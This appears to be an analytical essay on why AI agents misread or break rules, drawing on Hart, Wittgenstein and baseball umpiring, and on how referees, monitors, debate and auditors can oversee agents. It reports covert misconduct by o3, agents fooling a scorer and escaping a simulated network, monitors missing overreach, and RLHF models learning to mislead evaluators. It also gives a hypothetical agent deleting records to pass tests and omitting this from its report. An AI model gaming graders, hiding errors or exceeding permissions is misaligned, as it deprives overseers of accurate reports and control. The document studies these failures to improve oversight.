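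OpenAI and Apollo Research applied this method in 2025, using a short set of principles against deceiving people and secretly breaking rules. In their tests, o3's rate of covert misconduct fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced misconduct. The improvement may therefore be smaller in real use.

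OpenAI calls deliberative alignment helpful but incomplete, and explains why its models still depart from the Model Spec. Training can accidentally teach a model to break a rule and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Models can also lag behind the Model Spec, because OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists revisions in both August and October 2026, so a model that finished training in September could not have learned the latest text.

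A company that changes its guidelines every week can't rely on training to teach them to an agent. It has to put them in the prompt or in a file the agent can look up, and the agent may never open the file or may lose track of a rule during a long job.

### How well models follow long rulebooks

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer requires a bot to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three. The correct response is one haiku. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

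| Model | Share of responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Some of the difference between older and newer models comes from changes to the Model Spec after the older ones were trained. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight clauses by importance, so a lapse in style counts as much as dangerous advice. The test also doesn't cover agents that take actions or users who try to trick the model, so a high score is little evidence that a coding agent won't delete a database.

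The grading provides some evidence about rulebooks. The grader had the whole Model Spec and a short note on what compliance meant in each conversation. Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should in theory have been enough, but that the notes made the grading more accurate. So a capable model with the complete document still benefited from help applying it to particular cases.

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models from six developers, tested whether each developer's models followed that developer's published rules, using the developer's own models as judges. Even by this undemanding standard, the audit found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

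Customer-service tests come closer to an agent's work. In 2024, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, which gives an agent a shop's or airline's policy document, access to its order or booking system, and a simulated customer to help. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. Newer models do much better, but repeated attempts remain useful because they are a better test of modal safety than a single attempt. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, if the attempts are independent.

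An agent can also remember a rule without noticing that it applies. Suppose a company keeps its old customer records in a file called "cache_2014". The agent remembers that it must never delete customer records, but it mistakes the file for temporary data and deletes it to free up space. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, would call this an *instrumental mistake*, a mistake about the facts, as opposed to a *mistake of intention*, which concerns the agent's goals and limits. Rewording the ban wouldn't help here, but a list of where the company keeps its records would.

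### Tactics that the rules allow

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an unusual failure by Claude Opus 4.5 on the successor to τ-bench. A customer wanted to change a flight, but the airline's policy did not allow changes to basic economy tickets, so the correct response under the benchmark was to refuse. Instead, the agent found that it could upgrade the ticket to a higher class, which the policy allowed, and then change the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure, but Anthropic considered it a legitimate solution.

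Deciding who was right requires knowing why the airline bans changes. If it wants customers to pay more for flexibility, someone who pays for an upgrade has done what it wanted. If it wants to keep cheap seats from changing hands at the last minute, the upgrade may defeat the purpose of the ban.

Badea and Artus argue that rules always leave this sort of opening. Their *Interpretation Problem* is that any rule or goal has unlimited interpretations, including some that are not incorrect but that its author would reject. Their best example comes from American football. In the "flying wedge", a team linked arms in a V shape in front of the player with the ball and charged down the field. The rules did not forbid this, and it was very effective, but the sport's authorities banned it because it was dangerous and turned the game into a contest of brute strength.

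The rules did not mention the skill and creativity that the flying wedge threatened. Badea and Artus doubt that mentioning them would have helped, because a rule such as "always play artistically" also needs interpretation. They add that people may not have known how much they valued these qualities until the new tactic threatened them. Tax law has developed similarly. Accountants find an arrangement that obeys the law but defeats its purpose, legislators forbid it, and accountants look for another.

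A new tactic is different from a new interpretation of the rules, though Badea and Artus treat it as one. The players who invented the flying wedge all agreed on the existing meaning of the rules and found a tactic that those rules allowed. Rules can leave such a gap even when every word is perfectly clear. Badea and Artus rely on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein for the separate question of whether words can ever be perfectly clear. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a more modest answer to that question.

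### Open texture and the regress of rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly excludes an ordinary car, but may or may not exclude a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this uncertainty in general words *open texture*. A general word has a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones, and so do the words in a longer definition.

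Hart traced the difficulty to two human limitations. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, and for this reason their aims are also partly unsettled. Those who banned vehicles from the park had decided that peace and quiet was worth keeping cars out. They had not decided whether it was worth more than the pleasure of children with toy cars, because they hadn't thought of toy cars. When a toy car turns up, even a perfect reader may find no existing wish about it, and someone has to make a decision. The same may be true of an AI agent's principal, so an agent can sometimes lack access to part of the intended objective because that part doesn't exist yet.

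Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that even the clear cases depend on purpose. He asked whether the rule would forbid putting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is obviously a vehicle, but banning the memorial doesn't seem to serve the rule's purpose. Fuller's example is a problem for any agent that considers a rule's purpose only when the wording is unclear.

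Wittgenstein makes a more radical argument in the *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagines a teacher who trains a pupil to write a series by adding 2 each time. The pupil does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he understood the instruction this way from the beginning. The teacher could add a rule for interpreting "add 2", such as "do the same after 1,000 as before". But the pupil might understand "the same" differently too, and any further rule would have the same problem.

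Badea and Artus conclude from this regress that a better set of rules can't overcome the Interpretation Problem. This is correct but incomplete. Wittgenstein thought the regress showed that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't another interpretation of it, not that a rule can mean anything. People show this grasp in what they call following or breaking the rule in actual cases. Almost everyone who learns to add 2 writes 1,002 after 1,000 because of shared training and practice, not because they have read a definitive explanation.

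### How people manage with incomplete rules

Players of games also depend on shared practice. In 1981, the philosopher Fred D'Agostino argued that every game has an *ethos* as well as formal rules. *Cheaters Never Prosper?* (Hemmingsen, 2020) explains the ethos as a socially determined interpretation that lets people apply the rules in practice. It distinguishes acts that follow the formal rules, acts that break them but are acceptable, and acts that break them and are unacceptable. Many spectators regard a footballer's deliberate foul to prevent a likely goal as an acceptable breach that is part of the game.

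The ethos can vary while the written rules stay the same. In ice hockey and American football, for example, referees tend to ignore more infractions in play-offs than in the regular season. A player who knew only the rulebook would misjudge what referees allow.

Shared practice also covers things that nobody writes down. In *The right way to play a game*, Nguyen points out that a novel is a set of words to read in order, and that someone who read them at random would not have read the novel. Readers learn this from the practice of reading novels. Nguyen adopts the philosopher Sherri Irvin's view that an artist needs to give explicit instructions only to depart from an established practice. Similarly, the payment company needn't tell its agent that records matter to a business, but it must mention anything unusual about its own records.

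In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI agent's objective to a contract. Contracts are almost always incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, describing every contingency is expensive, and a court can't verify some of the things they care about. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and someone later puts a vase in her path. She will walk around the vase even though her contract doesn't mention it, but a robot with the same incentive will knock it over.

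Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the norms and institutions that fill the gaps in the worker's contract. She knows her community's norms, and she expects that a court or her employer would treat care for the employer's property as an implied term of her job. A robot with only a reward function has no such source for the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore recommend building agents that can learn how a community would judge an act and treat that judgement as part of what they have agreed to do.

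The comparison is limited because a worker can lose her job or reputation, which gives her a reason to respect implied terms even if she doesn't care about the vase. Most AI agents have nothing comparable to lose when a task goes wrong. Unless training has already penalized them for breaking the norms, knowing the norms has to be enough to make them comply.

### How far language models share the practice

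When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made this comparison, no AI agent knew much about human norms. Language models have since learned many of them from text, so a current model asked to carry boxes would very probably avoid the vase. Models also continue number series as people do, and can explain why the toy car is a harder case than the ordinary one. They share a great deal of human practice, in the sense that they can predict what people would say about a rule.

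People learn to follow rules by trying, making mistakes and having others correct them, so reading about a practice might not replace taking part in it. Models also have a kind of apprenticeship, because developers correct them through feedback on millions of responses. The difficulty is what models learn from that feedback.

Hemmingsen's main argument, about gambling, suggests what could go wrong. He considers people who play roulette only for the money. Since roulette involves no skill, he argues, the only ethos left is to win the prize. If one interprets the rules in light of that ethos, cheating that deceives the judge becomes an acceptable part of the game, even though it breaks the formal rules.

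Whether or not this conclusion is right about casinos, it bears on training. If a grader rewards an agent for passing tests and never checks how it passed them, the agent's position resembles that of Hemmingsen's gambler. It may read the same rulebook as the engineer and know the engineer's purposes, but it has learned a practice in which deceiving the grader is how one plays. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved rather like this when they spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate to a scorer.

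Zhang and colleagues' stress test also counts against assuming that human text is enough. The twelve models had trained on much of the same public writing, but they made different choices in tens of thousands of cases. A principal therefore can't count on two models to fill the same gap in the same way. The result doesn't show that models fail to share human values, because people would disagree about many of these cases too.

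Badea and Artus hope to avoid the problem by giving agents values instead of more rules. They suggest *relational values*, such as being trusted by a particular person, because that person's opinion provides a measure of success. But an agent can gain trust by hiding its mistakes, so the person's opinion is another proxy, with the same weaknesses as any other. Their suggestion of limiting what an agent can affect is more convincing. They propose that our exposure to the Interpretation Problem grows in proportion to a machine's causal connection to the world. Exact proportionality is hard to believe, given how much damage one command can do. But if the payment company's agent has no permission to delete records, how it interprets "delete" matters much less.

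### Weighing the rule against the goal

An agent that understands a rule may still break it when the goal is hard to reach otherwise, as the earlier experiments with impossible tasks showed. A rulebook can at least make clear which consideration should take priority. The Model Spec does this with levels of authority, and the October 2026 revision changed the level of a principle that matters to the payment company.

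In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed this principle, controlling side effects, among the ways to reduce the damage from a model's own errors. Under the more detailed guidance, a model should avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the objective and spare people unpleasant surprises, while still getting the work done. According to thezvi, OpenAI has now moved the principle from the highest level of authority to the user level. A user can therefore set it aside, but only with an explicit instruction. An engineer who writes "make the tests pass, and hurry" hasn't given one, so the agent should still be careful with the old records.

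Instructions at the same level can also conflict. In an example thezvi discusses, a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. The later instruction takes priority only if the user shows they remember the earlier one; otherwise the model should check. If the engineer wrote the company's ban on deleting records and later says "clear out the old data", an agent that follows this principle would ask whether she means the customer records.

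The revision also requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. A developer or user can't set this rule aside merely by implying that nothing is real. The rule would have been relevant to the agents that left the UK government's simulated network, and it might help with the bank's server, because an agent could not assume that charges sent to a server with a test-like name are harmless. But thezvi notices that the rule mentions only *side* effects. The rule is obviously meant to cover trial charges, but its wording may let an agent that sends them on purpose classify them as direct effects of its work and conclude that they are exempt.

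### A rule for the customer records

The payment company could try three versions of its own rule:

- **A:** "Never delete customer records."
- **B:** "Never delete, alter or make unreadable any customer record."
- **C:** "Keep every customer's payment history complete and readable, because we need it to settle disputes, pay refunds and obey the law."

| What the agent might do | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
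| Delete every record in the old format | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Throw away the only key that decrypts the records | Unclear | Forbids | Forbids |
| Convert the old dates to the new format | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| Add a refund to a customer's record | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| Remove invented customers left over from testing | Unclear | Unclear | Allows |
| Erase records because a court has ordered it | Forbids | Forbids | Unclear |

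All three versions settle the case in which the company lost its records, a real gain for one line of text. Version B closes a loophole in version A, but it also forbids the repair the company wanted and much of the payment service's ordinary work. Following version B literally would make an agent useless, but an agent that got used to ignoring it might ignore other rules too.

Version C gives better answers in most of these cases because the agent can ask what the records are for. It also gives the agent more room to argue for deleting them. Suppose customers can dispute a charge for only 18 months, and the agent finds records that are nine years old. It might reason that nobody needs them for disputes or refunds any more, and delete them to make the tests pass. Version A would stop it. The company can combine the two by stating the purpose and forbidding the agent to delete a real customer's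 record without written approval from a named manager, even if the record seems to serve no purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly combine firm prohibitions with explanations.

With this addition, the agent no longer has to judge whether a deletion is justified, and the manager who knows about the court order can approve the deletion. The agent still has to recognise customer records and realise that throwing away a key amounts to deletion.

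There may also be cases that the manager can't look up. Suppose a customer asks the company to erase her history while another customer is disputing a payment the two of them shared. The company wants to respect her request but needs that history to settle the dispute. It has never had to choose between these aims, so no wording of the rule could have told the agent which one the company prefers.

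## Whether referees and oversight bodies can supply the missing access

When one customer wants her history erased and another needs that history for a dispute, someone at the payment company has to choose, and the agent can follow that choice only if it learns of it in time. A referee could help in three ways. She could *tell* the agent what the company wants before it acts, perhaps by answering its question about the two customers. She could *judge* the act afterwards, like an engineer reviewing the day's changes. Or she could *stop* the act, as the database does when the agent's account has no permission to delete anything.

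Of telling, stopping and judging, only telling gives the agent the information it lacks when it needs it. Stopping the agent protects the records whether or not it understands why they matter. Judging comes too late to change the act itself. It improves the next one only if the verdict reaches the agent, through further training or a new line in the guidelines file, since an agent that starts every job afresh doesn't remember earlier verdicts.

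A football referee who blows the whistle for a foul halts play, penalises the foul and shows both teams how strict the refereeing will be, all almost at once. With AI agents, different people and systems usually do these three things. An engineer who reviews finished code can't halt the job, and a permission setting that blocks a command doesn't show what the agent should have done.

### Rulings that are final and wrong

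In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart imagines a game that people play without a scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. They then appoint a scorer and make his rulings final, so a player who disagrees can't change the result. But the scoring rule is the same as before, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but the scorer has made a mistake.

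Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is the scorer's choice. That scorer can't make a mistake, because there is nothing for him to get right. A player in the ordinary game can work out the score unofficially by applying the same rule as the scorer, but in scorer's discretion she can only predict what he will choose.

Coding agents can differ in the same way. One kind tries to judge whether its repair is good, as the reviewer does, while the other tries to predict what the reviewer will accept. They behave alike until the reviewer makes a mistake that the second kind can foresee. OpenAI's o3 was moving towards the second kind during training, as it came to favour the grader over the user. Reinforcement learning encourages this because the reward depends on the reviewer's decision.

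Finality is only one sense of an official's discretion. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, lists three that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished. An official may have discretion because the decision takes judgement, because no other official can reverse it, or because the relevant authority has set no standard that binds him. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has to use judgement, while one ordered to take any five he likes has no standard to meet. Hart's scorer has discretion in the second sense, because no one can overrule him, but the scoring rule still binds him.

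If a company tells its reviewers to approve whatever looks fine to them, their approvals can't be wrong by the company's own standard. An agent that learns from those approvals can learn only the reviewers' tastes.

Courts can also set precedents, which scorers cannot. Hart points out that a later court can narrow a precedent by finding a relevant difference in the new case, or widen it by dropping a restriction. Even with this freedom, English courts have produced a vast number of rules as definite as those in any statute. A referee for AI agents could work in the same way. Suppose the manager decides that the company will delay an erasure request until any open dispute is over. If she only clicks "deny", she'll have to answer the same question again. If she writes down the ruling and her reason, later agents can look them up and reason from them in slightly different cases.

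Hart also helps with deciding what to leave to a referee. A flat rule against killing works because very little can outweigh someone's death. Reasonable care in driving is different because nobody can list in advance all the circumstances that would matter. Stopping to look for traffic, for example, is only a slight delay unless someone in the car is bleeding to death. Losing customer records is more like killing in this respect, so the company can forbid it outright. How long the agent may take the payment service offline for a repair depends on the day and the customers affected, so a person should decide it when the question comes up.

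### What umpires use besides the rules

Baseball has tested both ways of refereeing. In July 1983, George Brett of the Kansas City Royals hit a home run that put his team 5–4 ahead of the New York Yankees in the last inning. His bat had too much pine tar, a sticky substance that improves grip. Pitcher List's *Can We Ignore the Written Rules of Baseball* sets out the reasoning that followed. One rule required the removal of such a bat from the game, which the Yankees' manager took to mean that it was illegal. Under a second rule, a ball hit with an illegal bat was an illegally batted ball, and under a third, a batter who hit one was out. Joe Brinkman, the crew chief, said, "Rules are all an umpire has to work with." He and his crew applied all three rules, called Brett out and ended the game as a 4–3 win for the Yankees.

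The president of the American League, Lee MacPhail, overruled the umpires. Tallarita (2026) explains in *Calling Balls and Strikes* that MacPhail reasoned the tar had given Brett no unfair advantage. The rule was meant to save money, because tar spoiled balls and replacing them had been a real expense when baseball had less money. MacPhail thought Brett should have had to change his bat, but that cancelling the home run was unjust. The teams resumed the game a few weeks later, and the Royals won.

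In 1999 the philosopher J. S. Russell took Brinkman's remark as the title of a paper, *Are Rules All an Umpire Has to Work With?*, and answered no. One case in this debate, which SABR's *What Do Umpires Do Exactly?* also discusses, is an 1887 game between Louisville and Brooklyn. A Louisville player who had already scored got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher, which helped a teammate score too. The rules forbade interference by base runners, and a player who has scored is no longer a base runner, but the umpire, Wes Curry, still called a Louisville player out.

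Russell holds that umpires in such cases can draw on the principles that give the rules their purpose. The main one is to read the rules so that they preserve the skills the game is meant to test. Others concern competitive balance, fair play and the orderly conduct of the game. On this view, Curry was applying a principle of baseball rather than a private preference, because baseball is a contest of hitting, running and fielding, and letting retired runners wrestle with the catcher would have made it a different kind of contest.

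Tallarita extends the argument to the simplest call in baseball, whether a pitch is a ball or a strike. In the 1956 World Series, Don Larsen was one strike away from a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base. His last pitch was probably a few inches outside the strike zone. The batter, Dale Mitchell, let it pass, and the umpire, Babe Pinelli, called a strike. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould defended the call, arguing that a batter in that situation has to swing at anything close. The legal scholar Mitchell Berman replied, in correspondence with Tallarita, that the batter may have been imprudent to let the pitch go, but that this is no reason to count it as a strike. Tallarita concedes that Berman may be right about Gould, and claims only that the official rulebook can't settle whether an unwritten rule like Gould's exists.

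Berman's objection matters a good deal for AI agents. A referee who rules by purpose can correct a rulebook's mistakes, as MacPhail did, but an agent that has only the rulebook can't foresee those rulings. If the payment company's reviewer penalises the agent under an unwritten principle, the agent is again judged by a standard it can't access. The reviewer can avoid this by telling the agent the principle before it acts. For a few matters, such as deleting records, the company may do better with a reviewer who applies the rules as literally as Brinkman did. Tallarita himself notes that a sport's principles may favour literal umpiring.

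MacPhail's remedy also depended on players being able to return to the ninth inning and resume the game. A company can undo a deletion only if it has kept a copy of the data.

### How soon a referee has to step in

The timing of an intervention matters as much as its content. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a mathematical result about this, using an interactive version of their model in which the human looks at the state of the world at regular intervals. Each time, she can keep the current proxy, send a new one or switch the agent off.

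If the agent may raise its score in any way, the person overseeing it can guarantee that she ends up no worse off than before only by switching it off at once, and she can guarantee nothing better. Otherwise, the agent might destroy an enormous amount of content diversity for slightly more ad revenue, and it could do this before she next checks on it, however soon that is.

The result is better if the agent is *efficient*, meaning roughly that it never gives up more of an omitted attribute than the gain in its score requires. The human can then guarantee an improvement, at least for a while, by choosing a proxy that includes the attributes that currently matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure how much an attribute matters by the utility it adds per unit of budget, which they call its *sensitivity*. In the ranking service from earlier, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of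 1/(2*s*). At the starting point, (1, 1, 7, 7), ad revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 1/2, while diversity and well-being each have 1/14, so revenue and engagement belong in the proxy.

They belong there until the service reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal. Beyond that point, diversity and well-being matter more, and the proxy that has so far done nothing but good starts to do harm. Suppose the agent raises revenue and engagement by one point each per week, while the other two attributes fall together:

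| Week | State | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16.0 |
| 3 | (4, 4, 5.8, 5.8) | 19.7 |
| 4 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20.0 |
| 5 | (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) | 19.5 |
| 6 | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 16.0 |

A referee who looks every week can stop the agent at the best state. One who looks every three weeks finds the service better than ever in week 3, but the whole gain has gone by her next visit. If the agent works ten times as fast, even the weekly referee is too late, because the agent will have driven diversity and well-being to zero before her first visit. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition, the distance the agent can travel between checks must be small enough to keep it within the region where the current proxy is a good one. A company that replaces its agent with a faster one therefore needs to check it more often, even if the new agent is otherwise no worse.

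The guarantee can also stop holding before the service reaches the best state. Suppose the service is at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), with a utility of 19.2, and the proxy can include only two attributes. The first three attributes are tied as the most sensitive. Whichever two of them the referee picks, an efficient agent might lower utility by taking resources from the one left out instead of from the fourth, which has plenty to spare.

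For this to work, the referee has to see the state of the whole service, including the community well-being that the designers left out because it was hard to measure, and know which attributes matter most now. This takes less knowledge than writing out everything the principal wants, since she only has to rank the attributes at one moment. But if she can't see well-being either, she won't know when to intervene.

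The coding agent fits the hopeful version of the model badly. It can delete every old record with one command, so there is no gradual decline for anyone to notice between checks. Deleting the records is also inefficient in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense if the same tests could pass with the records intact. The agent is therefore closer to their worst case, in which no interval between checks is short enough. What protects the company is a check *before* the command runs. (Whether the agent has a reason to wait for the answer is the question that the off-switch game addressed.)

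### Approving actions one at a time

Many coding agents ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect referee would approve them. But someone who has just approved fifty harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely.

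In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. This is a sensible way to supervise work whose mistakes an engineer can fix later, such as untidy code, but a poor way to protect the only copy of a database, whose loss can't be undone.

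Anthropic's alternative was a referee, a second model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and blocks any that go beyond what the user has authorised. It missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In many of the missed cases, it identified the action as risky and looked for the user's consent, but accepted as consent something the user had said about a narrower matter. Like the agent, the referee could not determine how far the user's permission extended.

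An extra referee is therefore most useful when it knows something that the agent doesn't. The manager who knows about the court order can correct an agent that preserves too much. But an engineer who mistakes the bank's misleadingly named server for a test server will approve the trial charges, however carefully she reads the request.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

People who judge an agent's work afterwards often see less than the agent did. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between clips. In one case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to be holding the ball. People gave honest feedback on what they saw, and that feedback trained the hand to appear to grasp the ball without doing so.

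In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Leon Lang and colleagues (2024) analyse training based on the judgments of people who see only part of what happened but judge as if they had seen all of it. Such training favours whatever behaviour looks best to them. Lang and colleagues prove that, compared with an agent that does what people really want, the resulting agent will make people overestimate its results, sacrifice some of what people want in order to impress them, or do both. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and a person reads the log. The agent can hide its error messages so that a failed installation looks successful, or it can fill the log with detail the person doesn't want in order to prove that the installation worked.

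If designers know what the person could see, they can sometimes correct for it and recover what she wanted. In other cases, two different objectives would have produced the same feedback, so more feedback of the same kind can't distinguish them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, reports a similar effect with human evaluators who had three to ten minutes per answer. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming problems.

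An engineer who grades the coding agent's work by its closing summary is in the same position. The agent correctly reports that all the tests pass but doesn't mention the records it deleted. If her grade is used to train the agent, she has rewarded the deletion. She would do better to compare the database before and after the job, because that comparison doesn't depend on what the agent chose to report.

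### Letting agents argue before a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) propose helping a judge who can't see everything by having two AI systems argue in front of her. They hope that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one, so that a judge who couldn't find a flaw herself can recognise it once an opponent points to it. They show that with perfect players, a judge who can only make quick checks could in theory settle any question in the class of problems called PSPACE. Without the debate, she could settle only those in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

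"AI safety via debate" also reports a toy experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from four pixels of the image. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 48.2% of the time. When two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, it was right 85.2% of the time. The judge still saw only four pixels, but the players had an interest in showing it the ones that mattered.

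In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate the answers to questions about a story. The debaters could quote from the story, but the judges couldn't read it. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly with a debate, compared with 60% unaided. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate consistently beat having a single AI adviser argue for one answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

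Debate therefore suits cases in which at least one debater has access to the missing information. If the agent proposes to delete the old records, an opponent could search the company's files and quote a refund policy that depends on them. With the bank's server, both debaters would read the same misleading name, and neither would know there was anything to dispute. The story experiments also had correct answers fixed in advance. But when the company has never decided between two of its aims, a debate can alert the manager to the conflict, and she still has to decide.

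### When the test itself is wrong

Automatic tests serve as the referee in much of the training and evaluation of coding agents. *SWE-bench Verified*, for many months the best-known measure of coding ability, has 500 repair tasks from public software projects. Before OpenAI released it in 2024, software developers checked a larger collection of tasks and removed those with unfair tests or other faults.

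In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, since faulty tests are one reason models fail.

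A test can reject good work by requiring something the description never mentions, such as a particular function name. An agent that fully understands the description will then fail, while one that saw the original repair during training may pass. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so on those problems the tests could favour an agent that remembered an answer over one that worked it out.

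Hart thought that a game can survive some wrong rulings, but that past a certain point the players are no longer playing cricket or baseball. Epoch AI had rated the benchmark "Flawed" by September 2026. Training agents on tests like these creates a more serious problem than a misleading score, because the agents learn that reading the task carefully earns less reward than guessing what the test writer had in mind.

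The auditors could find these faults because they could check a rejected solution against the description and see that it did what the description asked. A grader that scores an essay for helpfulness is harder to audit, because there may be no agreed answer to compare its scores with.

### Evaluators, auditors and the law

Everything so far concerns referees who rule on particular acts. Oversight bodies work at a greater distance, and economists' work on delegation helps to explain what they can and can't do. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, takes three gaps in information from that work. In the payment service, they look like this:

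- *Hidden action:* the company can't see what the agent did between the instruction and the finished code.
- *Hidden information:* before it hires the agent, the company can't tell how good or how careful it is.
- *Non-verifiability:* the company and the developer both know what happened, but neither can prove it to a court or regulator.

LaCroix points out that any of these can cause trouble even when the principal and the agent have the same goal. He concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, in which institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs. His argument shows that a better objective can't be the whole answer, but not that institutions will do better. A regulator who relies on a developer's account of its agents is also a principal facing hidden actions.

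An oversight body's access therefore depends largely on the developer. METR could study the attack on Hugging Face in detail because it had the agents' transcripts. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to accept *embedded evaluators*, people from outside organisations who would work inside the company. According to the news agency ANI (September 2026), Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. At the end of the month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor. The Associated Press (September 2026) described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

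An embedded evaluator could considerably reduce hidden action and hidden information by reading training logs and testing a model before its release. But if she can neither delay a release nor publish her findings without the company's consent, her access still leaves the company with the final say over its own conduct.

Oversight bodies also work slowly compared with an agent. METR published its findings about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. These deadlines are short for a public authority, but an agent can delete a database in less than a second, so no auditor or regulator can referee individual commands. They can require the company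 to have a referee, to keep records that the agent can't alter, and to test whether its permission settings work.

Their findings also go to the developer and the public rather than to the agent. For a finding to guide an agent, the developer has to turn it into training, a rule or a restriction, and this step can fail in the many ways described in earlier sections. The UK's AI Security Institute learned from its own incident that models need explicit instructions about how they may use the internet. An evaluator who learns this can add the instructions to her next test the same day, but a payment company will benefit only if it reads the report or the developer trains the lesson into the next model.

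### Who specifies the overseer's objective

Every overseer works to an objective that someone has specified, and that objective can leave things out too. An auditor whose checklist covers leaked data but not lost data would pass the agent that deleted the old records. The company could hire a second auditor to check the first one's checklist, but someone would have to write the second auditor's instructions as well. Hart accepts that adding levels of oversight cannot solve this problem. Appeals have to end with a final authority, which will be fallible, and no set of rules can provide a remedy for every breach of the rules.

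He replies that the system never depended on an infallible last official. The standards that judges apply exist because most judges accept them, use them and criticise colleagues who depart from them, even when nobody can reverse the departure. A new judge helps to maintain these standards, but she didn't make them and can't change them just by ignoring them. The chain of overseers can therefore end in a group of people who hold one another to a standard that none of them controls. The history of *SWE-bench Verified* supports this, because the developers who screened the tests in 2024 missed many faults that other people later found by looking at the same descriptions and code.

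This is probably the best reply to the regress, but it requires overseers who can see one another's rulings and don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss one harmful change in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they miss the same changes, the pair still misses one in ten. Two copies of the same language model are likely to be closer to the second case. METR had a version of this problem when it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts.

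The overseers also have to accept the standard as their own. Hart says we can tell that a chess player accepts a rule if he cites it to justify his moves and criticises breaches of it, including his own. AI graders can do this fluently, but so could the agents that broke rules they had just recited. We therefore need to test whether the standard guides an AI overseer in the same way that we test the agent it oversees.

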